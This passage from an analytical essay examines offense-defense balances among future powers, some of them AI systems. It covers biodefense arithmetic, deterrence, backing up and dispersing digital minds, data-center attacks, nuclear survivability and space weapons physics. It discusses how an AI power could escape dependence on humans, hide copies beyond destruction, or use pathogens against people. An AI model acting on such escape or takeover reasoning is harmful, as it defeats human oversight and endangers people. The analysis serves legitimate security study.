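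Turner estimates that producing an agent could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and staff cost billions. If the costs were $500,000 and $5 billion, the defender would spend $10,000 for every dollar the attacker spent, a far worse ratio than when a defender fires a Patriot missile at a cheap drone. But the attacker's figure leaves out failed attempts, and the defender's spending can protect against many attacks.

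The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) also says that offense may currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. It cites the same RAND paper, so it is not independent support. The RAND paper's list gives reasons why attackers might have an advantage but does not measure its size.

Most of this work is about terrorists and other small groups, and some proposed safeguards limit what these groups can obtain. For example, AI companies block dangerous requests, and suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA. These safeguards would not restrain an AI power with its own models and laboratories. Such a power would also have as much money and equipment as its rival, so the defender would lose the one advantage RAND found.

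AI could also help defenders. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect it to improve detection and crisis response as well as weapons. Amodei thinks new technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense, though he would not rely on that yet. The best reason to expect such a shift is that some defenses work even when the defender doesn't know which pathogen the attacker will use.

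### Blocking the air route

There are many possible pathogens, but they can reach people by only a few routes, such as air, water, food and touch. A defender that blocks a route protects against every pathogen that uses it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the attack surface would then be small enough to make defensive saturation possible.

In another RAND study, *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) asked what equipment could protect the United States until drugs or vaccines arrived. They assumed nearly the worst plausible pathogens, but also that officials would act quickly and the public would mostly follow instructions. They concluded that physical defenses are plausible, but because they assumed this cooperation, they did not test how well people would use the equipment.

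Patel and colleagues recommend reusable respirators for all vital workers and air cleaning in all vital workplaces to protect against a lethal disease that spreads quickly through the air. They recommend 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour from air cleaning, each of which reduces the pathogen in a room's air as much as one air change from ventilation would. Portable cleaners filter the air, and germicidal ultraviolet lamps inactivate pathogens in it. If ventilation already provides one air change per hour and air cleaning adds 2.5, the concentration of pathogen in well-mixed air settles at 1/3.5, or 29 percent, of its previous level.

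This stops an outbreak only if it brings the reproduction number, R, below 1. R is the average number of people each infected person infects, so if it starts at 3, the defender must prevent more than two-thirds of transmission.

Suppose half of all transmission happens through shared air in rooms that get the extra air cleaning. The share of transmission that remains is

0.5 + 0.5 / 3.5 ≈ 0.643

so R falls from 3 to 1.9, and the outbreak still grows. Now suppose people also wear respirators in the situations that cause 60 percent of the remaining transmission, and that the respirators prevent 90 percent of it there. This leaves 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46 of the remaining transmission, and

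R = 3 × 0.643 × 0.46 ≈ 0.89

Without any defense, 1,000 initial infections would lead to about 59 million new infections in the tenth round of transmission. That number would fall to about 700,000 with air cleaning alone, and to about 300 with air cleaning and a second defense.

| Defense | Transmission that remains | R if it starts at 3 | R if it starts at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3 | 10 |
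| Air cleaning in some rooms | 64% | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Air cleaning in some rooms, respirators in some situations | 30% | 0.89 | 3.0 |
| Both, everywhere | 3% | 0.09 | 0.29 |

In this example, wearing respirators in more situations helps more than improving them. A perfect respirator worn in the same situations would lower R only from 0.89 to 0.77, while wearing the ordinary one all the time would lower it to 0.19. The hardest place to extend their use is probably the home, where people eat and sleep near one another without respirators.

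Once R is below 1, a contagious weapon behaves much more like an ordinary one. At an R of 0.89, each person the attacker infects leads to about nine infections, including the first. To infect 10 million people, the attacker would have to infect more than a million directly. The defender could also tolerate some failures, which weakens RAND's argument that attackers can afford to fail and defenders cannot.

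The equipment could be cheap by military standards. At an assumed $50 each, respirators for 50 million workers would cost $2.5 billion, about a third of CBO's estimate of the cost of defending 100 bases against small drones. Defenders would have to buy them in advance, as *Innovate and Stockpile* (Montazeri and Sandbrink, 2023) recommends for essential workers. The paper notes that SARS killed 11 percent of people known to have it, and Middle East respiratory syndrome about 33 percent. With a disease that lethal, unprotected workers might stay home, and supplies of power, water and food could fail.

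The weakest part of this case is the practical evidence. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete research on how well resilience measures work against AI-related threats. The coverage and effectiveness in the example are assumptions, and replacing them with measured values would take trials in real homes and workplaces.

### Hidden outbreaks and contaminated surroundings

Stockpiled respirators don't help if a disease spreads widely before anyone has symptoms. To detect such a disease, Patel and colleagues recommend reading all the genetic material in wastewater from ten major international airports and in nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. This method can find a pathogen that nobody was looking for. If one person in 1,000 were infected, about ten volunteers would be infected too.

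The airport program would read 145 billion short pieces of genetic material a day, which would cost about $53 million a year at an assumed price of one dollar per million pieces. If infections double every four days and the outbreak is found 20 days sooner, 1/32 as many people will have caught the disease when the response begins.

A pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment is harder to stop. People can catch it without meeting an infected person, so lowering transmission between people is not enough. Patel and colleagues consider sealed suits and shelters that pump in filtered air, keeping the pressure slightly higher inside than outside so that air leaks out rather than in. They recommend building and testing prototypes, because basic questions about how well this equipment works are still unanswered.

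### When both powers depend on people

A contagious weapon can spread back to the country that released it. This danger, called backfire, gives any power with a human population a reason not to use such a weapon, even if nobody would ever identify it as the attacker. The threat of retaliation also deters attackers, but only if the victim can work out who was responsible, which may be difficult with a disease that spreads unnoticed. A 2025 paper from the Hoover Institution describes a faked attack, with no real virus, that could serve as a pretext for sanctions or military action.

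Amodei is generally skeptical of international cooperation on AI, but he thinks biological weapons might be an exception because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. States share this interest because people run and inhabit all of them.

Defenses can weaken this restraint. If one power has equipment that keeps R below 1 at home and its rival does not, it can release a pathogen with much less fear of the consequences. The Course Correct gives a similar example, in which border walls made a neighbor's biological weapons safer to use. Amodei thinks advances in biology may allow more selective weapons, and these would also reduce the risk of backfire.

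If both powers have good defenses, an attacker has less to fear but also much less to gain. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* proposes a national strategy based on reducing what an attacker could gain. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a RAND strategy also treats preparedness for outbreaks as a form of deterrence. The most dangerous time may therefore be when only one side has protection. Rivals could shorten that period by sharing designs for air cleaners and respirators, which reveal little about their weapons.

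### When only one power depends on people

The risk that a biological weapon will backfire does not restrain a power that neither needs living things nor cares about them. It would still restrain an AI system that faithfully served a human population, even if robots did all the system's work, because the weapon could kill those people.

The two balances that make up the compound balance would then be very unequal. The AI could attack with pathogens, but the human side could not respond the same way because there would be nobody to infect. It could still bomb the AI's power plants or attack its computers, so deterrence would have to depend on those threats. The human side would also need defenses that can withstand repeated attacks, since such an AI would lose very little if an attempt failed.

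How strong those defenses must be depends on the AI's objective. An AI might defeat a rival state by making most of the workforce too sick or frightened to work. Killing everyone is far harder. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes an attempt to work out whether AI could do it. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team still judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.

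### How long an AI power needs human workers

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI trying to cause human extinction would fail unless it could keep running without human support. Today's AI could not, because people make its chips, replace broken parts and operate the power plants that supply its data centers. An AI that released a deadly pathogen now would probably cause its own shutdown before long, even though no pathogen can infect a computer.

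This indirect vulnerability could disappear well before automation is complete, because a small workforce is much easier to protect than a large one. Suppose an AI power's essential industries employ 10 million people. If robots took over 99 percent of the work, 100,000 people would remain, few enough to live at sealed sites with their own air and food. But the remaining workers might be the hardest to replace. If a chip factory lost the only people able to repair one machine, production could stop even though robots did everything else.

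Spare parts could also keep an AI power running while robots replace its workers. If robots can do one-sixteenth of the essential work and their number doubles every six months, they would need two years to take over all of it. An AI power with two years of spare parts could therefore survive the sudden loss of its entire workforce. With parts for only one year, it would run out when robots could do a quarter of the work. This assumes that robots can already build more robots without people, since otherwise the doubling would stop when the workers were gone.

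An AI power's reliance on human workers therefore gives everyone else some protection, but that protection may end without anyone noticing. Companies buy robots and store spare parts for ordinary commercial reasons, so the same purchases could prepare an AI power for a pandemic without revealing a hostile plan.

If one AI power relies on human workers and another does not, a pandemic could cripple the first and leave the second untouched. The vulnerable power could protect its workers with respirators, clean air and shelters, or it could automate faster. Automating would make its industry safer, but if the power did not value people for their own sake, it would then have less reason to keep them alive.

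### Mirror life and harm to the whole biosphere

In 2024, a group of prominent scientists warned against creating mirror life. As Amodei explains, the molecules of living things have a "handedness," like a left or right hand, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror organism would use the reversed versions. Existing enzymes might be unable to break it down, so it could spread uncontrollably, crowd out other life and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth.

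According to the report published with the warning, mirror bacteria might plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Amodei stresses that the creation of mirror life and its effects are very uncertain, but he thinks AI far more capable than today's might greatly shorten the time needed to create it.

Using mirror life as a weapon would be suicidal for a power that needed the biosphere, so it might appeal only to an attacker that wanted to die or to make an extreme threat. As with gray goo, a machine power with no use for plants, animals or people would not have this reason to avoid it.

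General-purpose defenses would help people more than ecosystems. Filters trap particles mainly by size, so they should stop mirror bacteria as well as ordinary ones, but no one can filter the air over a forest or an ocean. People in shelters would also need food, and 340 million of them would eat about 75 million tonnes a year at 0.6 kilograms of dry food per person per day. Stockpiles could cover a temporary emergency, but if crops could never grow outdoors again, survivors would need sealed farms with their own water and power.

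### When neither power depends on biology

Pathogens would have very little effect on the outcome of a conflict between two powers that need no living things. Neither could use them to stop the other's factories or disable its weapons, so the outcome would depend on other means of attack. Biological weapons might still matter slightly if one side had human allies or used living cells in manufacturing.

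People and ecosystems would remain exposed and might have less protection than before. Neither power would lose anything important in an outbreak, so neither would have a selfish reason to prevent accidents, monitor for new diseases or keep agreements against biological weapons. If people still controlled some territory, they could maintain their own air cleaning and shelters, provided both powers left them enough energy and materials.

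## Backups, copying and dispersal as defenses

A mind that exists as data can survive the destruction of the computer it runs on if another copy exists elsewhere, so an enemy would have to destroy every copy to eliminate it. The same is true of an institution whose rules, records and decision-makers are all software. An AI power of this kind might therefore survive bombing as well as pandemics, although its minds would still need computers and electricity to run.

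Hanson (2016), an economist, describes in *The Age of Em* what a society of ems might be like. Ems are copyable computer emulations of particular human brains, but much of what he says about copying would apply to any AI. He expects ems to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own experience. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he argues that deleting a recent copy would be a small loss, but deleting every copy would be a great one. He concludes that ems need not fear death in war but would still fear war's destruction.

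### Why the attacker has to succeed everywhere

Suppose an attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying each site that holds a copy, and the outcome at one site does not affect the others. The chance that no copy survives is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of sites, which is about 35 percent for 10 sites and 0.5 percent for 50.

A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that disables many sites at once. If there is also a 5 percent chance of one that destroys every copy, the chance of losing all 50 is

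0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.055

| Sites with a copy | All lost, if sites fail independently | All lost, with a 5% common-cause risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 38% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 5.0% |

Adding copies beyond about 50 sites barely reduces the chance of total loss. Halving the risk that a single cause destroys every copy would lower that chance at 50 sites from 5.5 to 3 percent, a larger reduction than any number of extra sites could achieve.

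A single cause can destroy many copies at once, such as a software flaw they all share, an update system with the authority to erase every site, or the theft of a list of their locations. A defender can reduce these risks by using several kinds of hardware and software and by keeping some copies offline, where no message can delete them. Separate groups could also hide copies without telling one another where they are.

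With backups, the attacker has to destroy every site because the defender needs only one to survive, whereas in the invasion model the attacker needs only one gap. Adding sites also forces the attacker to spread its weapons more thinly. Suppose an attacker has 100 missiles that each destroy their target 70 percent of the time. Against 50 sites, it can fire two at each, which gives it a 91 percent chance of destroying any one site and a 0.9 percent chance of destroying them all. Against 100 sites, it can fire only one at each, and its chance of destroying them all is practically zero. The attacker also has to find every site, and it can never be sure that it has found them all.

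### Storing pieces instead of whole copies

An erasure code protects data with less storage than full copies need. It adds pieces calculated from the original data, so that missing pieces can be worked out from the surviving ones. For example, a defender could protect the numbers 7 and 5 by storing 7, 5 and their sum, 12, at three different sites. If one site is lost, the other two numbers are enough to recover the third. This takes one and a half times the storage of the original data, while keeping two full copies would take twice the original storage.

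A larger code might turn a mind into 50 pieces, each a tenth of the mind's size, so that any 10 pieces can rebuild it. Together, the pieces take up as much storage as five full copies. The table compares the two methods when each piece or copy has its own site and sites fail independently.

| Chance that an attack destroys each site | Mind lost, with 5 full copies | Mind lost, with 50 pieces |
|---|---|---|
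| 50% | 3% | 0.0003% |
| 70% | 17% | 4% |
| 90% | 59% | 98% |

The code is about ten thousand times safer when half the sites survive, because about 25 pieces remain and the defender needs only 10. When only a tenth of the sites survive, about five pieces remain, too few to rebuild the mind. Erasure coding therefore protects very well against accidents and limited attacks, but a defender that expects near-total destruction needs some full copies or a code that works with fewer pieces.

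### What a restored copy has lost

A backup contains nothing that happened after it was made. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel imagines a character named Shriya who returns from a five-month-old backup. She remembers nothing from those months and has to retake a knitting course. Schwitzgebel compares her death to that of a video-game character who goes back to a save point. He thinks returning from a backup made at age five would be much more like ordinary death.

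The faster a mind runs, the sooner its backups go out of date. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed could lose almost three years of experience if its last backup was a day old. Backing it up every five minutes of its own time would require a new copy every 0.3 seconds. Sending copies to distant sites this often would require fast, permanent connections, which an attacker might use to reach the backups. An offline copy would be safer from such an attack, but a military AI restored from it might lack current codes and information about where its forces were or who had attacked it.

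Recent backups can also preserve damage. If an enemy secretly altered a mind 30 days ago, every backup made since then contains the alteration. The defender needs older copies too, preferably on storage that nobody can overwrite, and a way to check that those copies have not changed.

Restoring a mind also takes time. If it occupies a petabyte (a million gigabytes), sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours. As Hanson notes, a new copy needs blank hardware to run on. He estimates that the hardware cost of running an emulated mind is roughly proportional to its speed, so a power that lost 99 percent of its computers could keep all its minds running at one percent of their former speed. But they might be too slow to plan against an enemy whose computers were intact.

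### More copies for a thief to find

Storing copies of a mind at more sites helps protect it against destruction but makes theft more likely, because a thief needs only one copy. If a thief has an independent 1 percent chance of stealing the mind from each site, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 percent with 10 sites and 39 percent with 50.

Encryption can remove most of this risk for stored copies. The defender can encrypt every copy and divide the key among 50 sites so that any 10 shares are enough to reconstruct it, while fewer reveal nothing about it. If a thief has a 1 percent chance of stealing the share at each site, the chance of getting 10 is less than one in ten billion, provided that no common flaw exposes many sites at once. But the defender can't recover the key either unless at least 10 shares survive an attack, so requiring more shares improves protection against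 theft but weakens protection against destruction. A running mind is harder to protect because the computer normally has to decrypt it, which is a reason to store many copies but run the mind at only a few well-guarded sites.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that most of a state's wealth might lie in the skills of its digital minds, and that a single act of piracy could take it. It also points out that stealing a mind can amount to kidnapping. According to Hanson, most ems would fear theft because it could lead to torture, slavery or the exposure of their secrets. A captor could also threaten a stolen copy to extract concessions from the other copies.

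An attacker could also experiment on a stolen copy, looking for arguments or inputs that change its behavior. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker could perfect such a method on exact copies and then use it against the whole group. One theft could therefore give the attacker a way to disable every copy.

An attacker seeking conquest may also prefer taking over a rival's computers to destroying them. Bostrom and Shulman observe that killing a human population destroys a country's economic output, but replacing a population of digital minds can leave the hardware working for the conqueror. Backups would preserve the original minds, but without the hardware those minds could at best form a government in exile.

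### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

Iran's drone attacks on Amazon data centers in March 2026 tested backups and dispersal. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, groups its data centers into 39 regions worldwide. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains that each region has at least three separate zones, all within 100 kilometers of one another so that data can travel between them quickly. If one data center fails, others can usually take over.

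That arrangement works well against fires and equipment faults, which rarely affect two zones at once, but the war disrupted more than one. Halverson, in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure*, reported that the strikes seriously impaired two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates and that the extra traffic strained the third. In Bahrain, a nearby strike damaged one site, and EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports damage to a second site in April.

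Distant copies protected data much better than nearby ones. In September, AWS said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). But AWS could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones. In Bahrain, it had no way left to recover data that customers had not moved before the region went offline.

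The computing services were much slower to recover than the data. More than six months after the strikes, over 130 services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and only five at each location were working again, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Fire, power cuts and water from firefighting added to the damage. An AI power would probably try much harder to restore its computers than a company with spare capacity on other continents, but an enemy might keep attacking them.

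### Why infrastructure is harder to protect

AI data centers are usually far larger than the ones Iran hit, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion, Hindustan Times reports. At that price, the Emirates' planned 5-gigawatt campus would put at least $250 billion in one place. EnterpriseAM reports that the government is considering spreading the campus across the country. Officials have also raised the possibility of building underground and putting drone defenses near data centers.

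If the Emirates divided the campus into 50 sites of 100 megawatts, each would still be worth $5 billion. CBO priced a layered drone defense for a military base at $74 million, about 1.5 percent of each site's value. Protecting dispersed sites from drones may therefore be affordable, though that defense would not stop ballistic missiles.

Dispersed computers work together more slowly. Hanson calculates that ems running at 1,000 times human speed need to be within 15 kilometers of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. A signal at light speed takes 0.1 milliseconds to travel that distance and back, which would feel to them like a tenth of a second. If they were 10,000 kilometers apart, every reply would seem to take more than a minute. Partly for this reason, Hanson expects most ems to crowd into a few dense cities, which would make good targets.

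A large data center is also difficult to hide, because it turns almost all its electricity into heat. A gigawatt spread over a square kilometer is 1,000 watts per square meter, about as much as full sunlight. Even if the computers are buried, the heat still has to go somewhere. A thousand one-megawatt sites might pass for ordinary buildings, and an unpowered backup drive gives off no heat. An AI power can therefore hide a stored mind much more easily than a running one.

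Chip production is even more concentrated than computing. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print their finest features. New factories usually take years to build.

Data can be restored from one surviving copy, but to rebuild an industry, a defender needs at least one surviving factory of every essential kind. Suppose there are 20 essential kinds with three factories each, and an attack destroys each factory with an independent probability of 0.5. Each kind survives with probability 0.875, but the chance that all 20 survive is only 7 percent. With 10 factories of each kind, that chance rises to 98 percent. Stockpiles of parts, or general-purpose factories that can make one another's equipment, would reduce the number of factories the defender needs. If nanofactories work as Drexler projected,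 a single hidden one with a complete set of designs might restart an industry.

### Nuclear forces as a precedent

Nuclear powers have long planned for an enemy that tries to destroy all their weapons at once. To keep the ability to strike back, they harden missile silos with concrete and steel, move missiles around on trucks, and hide them in submarines. All three make the attack harder without requiring the defender to shoot anything down.

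Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that technology was weakening these protections, as better accuracy made hardening less effective and better sensors made hiding more difficult. The standard formula for the chance that a warhead destroys a silo shows how much accuracy matters:

P = 1 − 0.5^((L/C)²)

Here L is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and C is the distance within which half of all warheads land. If L is 100 meters, reducing C from 200 meters to 50 raises the chance that a warhead destroys the silo from 16 to 94 percent. To cancel that gain in accuracy, the defender would have to make the silo strong enough to survive an explosion four times closer.

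Mobile missiles depend for their survival on the attacker's information about their location being out of date. Suppose a truck carrying a missile can drive in any direction at 60 kilometers an hour, and a warhead destroys any truck within three kilometers. If 30 minutes pass between the last sighting and the explosion, the truck could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometers, and the attacker would need about 100 warheads to cover it. If only 10 minutes pass, the attacker would need about 11. An attacker that can track the truck continuously and redirect a warhead in flight needs only one.

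AI could shorten that delay by searching satellite and drone images as they arrive, but the defender can use tunnels and decoys, or attack the satellites. In the 2026 war, Iran kept launching missiles under heavy bombing by a much stronger coalition, which suggests that finding every launcher is still difficult. Those launches could have come from underground sites as well as trucks, so they do not measure how well either hiding method worked.

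Submarines are harder to find because light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so navies search mainly by sound. If a submarine could be anywhere in 10 million square kilometers of ocean and a sensor can hear it from 10 kilometers away, a navy needs about 32,000 sensors to cover the whole area. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would cost about $320 million. If a quieter submarine reduces the range to one kilometer, the navy needs about 3.2 million sensors, which would cost about $32 billion.

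AI could help the searcher by recognizing fainter sounds, which would extend each sensor's range. Doubling the range reduces the number of sensors needed by three-quarters. Automated factories might also make millions of sensors affordable, in which case growing investment could favor the searcher. The submarine's owner could respond with decoys and noise, or keep its fleet in waters where it can find and remove the sensors. The searcher would also have to keep all the sensors powered and connected.

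Even good sensors might not be enough to disarm a rival. If an attacker has an independent 0.9 probability of finding and destroying each of 10 submarines, it destroys them all 35 percent of the time, as with 10 backup sites. One surviving submarine could still destroy many cities. But the losses may not be independent, because a method that detects one submarine may detect all others of the same design. Before technological maturity, a secret breakthrough in sensing might expose a whole fleet. At maturity, both sides would know the best possible sensors and the quietest possible submarines, so the fleet's owner could at least plan for the worst. Whether those sensors could find those submarines is an open question about physics and cost.

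### Retaliation against a power with backups

Backups could weaken deterrence by making retaliation less frightening. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines a power made up of copied minds that willingly sacrifice themselves for the group. It could destroy its rival completely by striking first, but retaliation would destroy 90 percent of its own population. That would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but Shulman argues that the copied minds would accept it as no worse than the routine deletion of copies, because the power could replace the lost copies as it built new hardware from the spoils of war.

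Whether a power can withstand heavy losses of hardware depends on how fast it can rebuild. If it is left with a tenth of its hardware, it needs 3.3 doublings to recover. That takes less than four days if its industry doubles every day, but more than three years if it doubles every year, during which a third power could attack it while it is weak.

Retaliation can still deter such a power if it threatens something that backups do not protect, such as the last factories of an essential kind or territory that rivals would seize. The defender would need to know where those factories are and have enough weapons left after a first strike to hit them. A power that had hidden a complete set of factories as well as its data would be much harder to deter.

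## What physics allows kinetic and beam weapons to do

No beam or projectile can travel faster than light or deliver more energy than its owner put into it. These limits apply even to the best weapons a superintelligence could design, so we can calculate some properties of mature weapons today. The results depend mostly on distance, which strongly protects a power whose parts can move but gives almost no protection to one confined to a single planet.

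### The energy of a projectile

A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. TNT releases about 4.2 million joules per kilogram, so an object carries as much energy as its own mass of TNT when

½v² = 4.2 million J/kg, or v ≈ 2.9 km/s

Close to the speed of light, c, the energy grows faster than this formula predicts. The last four rows of the table use the relativistic version and match the figures in *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026).

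| Speed | Energy per kilogram, in TNT |
|---|---|
| 2.9 km/s | 1 kilogram |
| 10 km/s | 12 kilograms |
| 0.1c | 107 kilotons |
| 0.5c | 3.3 megatons |
| 0.9c | 28 megatons |
| 0.99c | 131 megatons |

*MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen 2013) puts the world's nuclear stockpile at 6.5 gigatons of TNT. About 61 tonnes of any material moving at a tenth of light speed would carry as much energy.

The attacker has to supply all of a projectile's kinetic energy. Accelerating one kilogram to 0.9c takes at least 32 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost $1.6 billion at five cents per kilowatt-hour. High speed also makes the projectile vulnerable to dust. Hitting a milligram of dust at 0.9c releases as much energy as 28 tons of TNT.

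### How tightly a beam can focus

Light spreads out as it travels, an effect called diffraction. The narrowest spot that a round mirror can make has a width of about

2.44 × λ × L / D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the mirror's diameter. With a wavelength of one micrometer, a 10-meter mirror makes a spot 24 centimeters wide at 1,000 kilometers. A one-gigawatt beam would be about 16 million times as intense there as sunlight.

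At one light-minute, or 18 million kilometers, the same mirror makes a spot 4.4 kilometers wide, and the beam is only 5 percent as intense as sunlight. To shrink the spot back to 24 centimeters, the attacker needs a mirror 180 kilometers across or a shorter wavelength. Diffraction therefore makes long-range beams expensive, but an attacker with enough resources can overcome it.

### What distance gives the defender

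No attacker can overcome the delay of light. An attacker one light-minute away sees where the target was 60 seconds ago, and its beam takes another 60 seconds to arrive. If the target accelerates unpredictably at 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of Earth's gravity, it can move

½ × 0.01 × 120² = 72 meters

in that time. A spotter next to the target would not help, because its report also travels at the speed of light.

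If the target is a ship 10 meters wide, it could be anywhere in a circle 144 meters wide, which has about 200 times the ship's area. The attacker can guess where the ship is or widen the beam to cover the whole circle. A mirror 300 meters across can make a spot that size, so a bigger mirror wouldn't help cover the circle. A one-gigawatt beam spread over the circle is 45 times as intense as sunlight. The area to cover grows with the fourth power of distance. At ten light-minutes, the ship can move 7.2 kilometers, and the same beam spread over the larger circle is half a percent as intense as sunlight.

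Constant dodging uses fuel. Accelerating at 0.01 m/s² requires about 860 meters per second of velocity change every day, more than most spacecraft could sustain for long. But moving the same 72 meters at a range of ten light-minutes takes a hundredth of the acceleration.

A much more powerful beam can cover a larger area and still destroy whatever is in it. Suppose the attacker controls the Sun's entire output. The beam would have to spread over a circle with a radius of two astronomical units (AU), twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun, to become as weak as sunlight at Earth. The next table gives the change in speed a target would need to reach the edge of that circle before the beam arrives, if it made the change just after the attacker's last sighting.

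| Distance between attacker and target | Age of the information when the beam arrives | Change in speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| One light-minute | 2 minutes | Impossible (faster than light) |
| One light-hour | 2 hours | 14% of light speed |
| 4 light-years | 8 years | 1.2 kilometers per second |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 2 millimeters per second |

Dodging is therefore hopeless within a solar system against a rival that controls a star, difficult but possible between neighboring stars, and very easy between galaxies. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg likewise thinks that spreading out far enough favors defense, while Earth orbit is dangerous because everything there is close together and moving fast.

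### War between galaxies

Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, considers war between galaxies, the case in which distance matters most. A civilization that controls Andromeda attacks one that controls the Milky Way, 2.5 million light-years away, and both have mature technology. Millidge, an AI researcher who says he is not a physicist, examines attacks with lasers, projectiles close to light speed, and invasion fleets. He concludes that the attacker would have to use far more energy than a prepared defender, and probably more than it could gain by winning.

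Lasers give no warning, because the first light to reach the defender is the attack itself. Millidge imagines lasers with a combined power of 10³⁵ watts, the output of many stars, converging on one target. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beams would do it in about a thousandth of a second. Millidge's figure of 10 microseconds is an arithmetic error. Planets and stars follow predictable paths, so they would be easy targets even if the attacker's information were five million years old.

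An unsigned physics review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that Millidge's mirrors are far too small. This is correct. He suggests widths of thousands of kilometers, but to make a spot 200 kilometers wide at that distance, the attacker needs

D = 2.44 × 10⁻⁶ m × 2.4 × 10²² m / 200,000 m ≈ 2.9 × 10¹¹ m

or about 2 AU. The review overcorrects, giving 100 to 1,000 AU in one place and even larger values in another. Two AU is the width of the Earth's orbit, so a swarm of solar collectors at that distance from a star would already be wide enough. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* dismisses intergalactic beams altogether, but it makes the spot from a one-kilometer mirror 1,000 times too wide and so underestimates the beam's intensity by a factor of a million.

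Correcting the mirror size would not save a planet. With mirrors only 1,000 kilometers wide, each spot would be 58 million kilometers across, and the Earth would intercept about one part in 20 million of the power. If the mirrors could survive the power passing through them, the Earth would receive 10³² joules in about six hours.

The review also argues that transmitters across a galaxy could not coordinate during a battle, since signals between them would take up to 100,000 years. They would not need to coordinate during an attack on fixed targets, because they could agree on a schedule long before. Only the mirrors around each star would need to work together precisely.

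Millidge's argument is strongest for moving targets. A habitat that changes its speed by 30 meters per second, about highway speed, can be half a light-year from its expected position when the beam arrives. Even a 10³⁵-watt beam would be no stronger than sunlight if it were spread over the whole area where the habitat could be. The attacker would do better to sweep a narrow beam across that area. Delivering 10 billion joules to each square meter, enough to boil away about 17 centimeters of steel, would take nearly three months for one habitat. Sweeping the face of a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide would take about two billion years.

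### Projectiles that can steer

A projectile can correct its aim as it approaches, so it is a better weapon than a laser against habitats that move. But the defender may see it coming, because light from the launch arrives first. At 0.9c, a projectile from Andromeda takes about 2.8 million years to arrive, roughly 280,000 years longer than that light.

The warning is much shorter if the defender first notices the projectile nearby. A defender who sees one at a distance of one light-hour has about 400 seconds to deflect it, not the 4,000 or so that the review assumes. The projectile takes about 4,000 seconds to cover that distance, but the light that reveals it takes 3,600 seconds to reach the defender. If the defender fires a laser at once, the beam meets the projectile when it is about 210 seconds from impact.

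A defender can push a projectile sideways to make it miss instead of destroying it. The review objects that this takes a lot of energy. It estimates that making a million-tonne projectile miss by 100 kilometers takes a sideways speed of 25 meters per second and about 10²⁰ joules of laser energy. That estimate assumes the defender has 4,000 seconds. Correcting the time to 210 seconds makes the required push 19 times as large and raises the energy to about 2 × 10²¹ joules. The projectile carries about 60,000 times that much energy, so the review's corrected numbers support Millidge's claim that deflecting a projectile takes much less energy than launching it.

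Delivering the energy in time is harder, especially when defending a planet. To miss the Earth, the projectile must move 6,400 kilometers sideways, which takes 64 times the energy. That is still only a thousandth of the energy the attacker used, but to deliver it in time the defender would need more than 3,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Early detection helps more than stronger lasers, because a defender that spotted the projectile a light-day away would have 24 times as long and need a 24th of the energy.

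Attackers could keep projectiles cold and dark to make them hard to detect. They could also split each projectile into many pieces near its target, or give it engines to correct its course after a defender deflects it. Millidge proposes placing sensors far outside the galaxy and spreading dust across likely routes. The dust would damage projectiles and make them visible. He thinks defenders have the advantage but does not claim to have proved it. An attacker that launched trillions of projectiles at once could overwhelm defenses at particular places, as in the invasion model.

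### Invasion fleets that must brake

An invading rocket must carry the fuel it needs to stop at its destination, and the amount rises steeply with speed. Suppose its exhaust leaves at 3 percent of light speed, which would be very good for a fusion engine. To land one tonne after traveling at 10 percent of light speed, the rocket must have a mass of about 28 tonnes when it begins braking. At 90 percent of light speed, it would need a third of the mass of the Earth.

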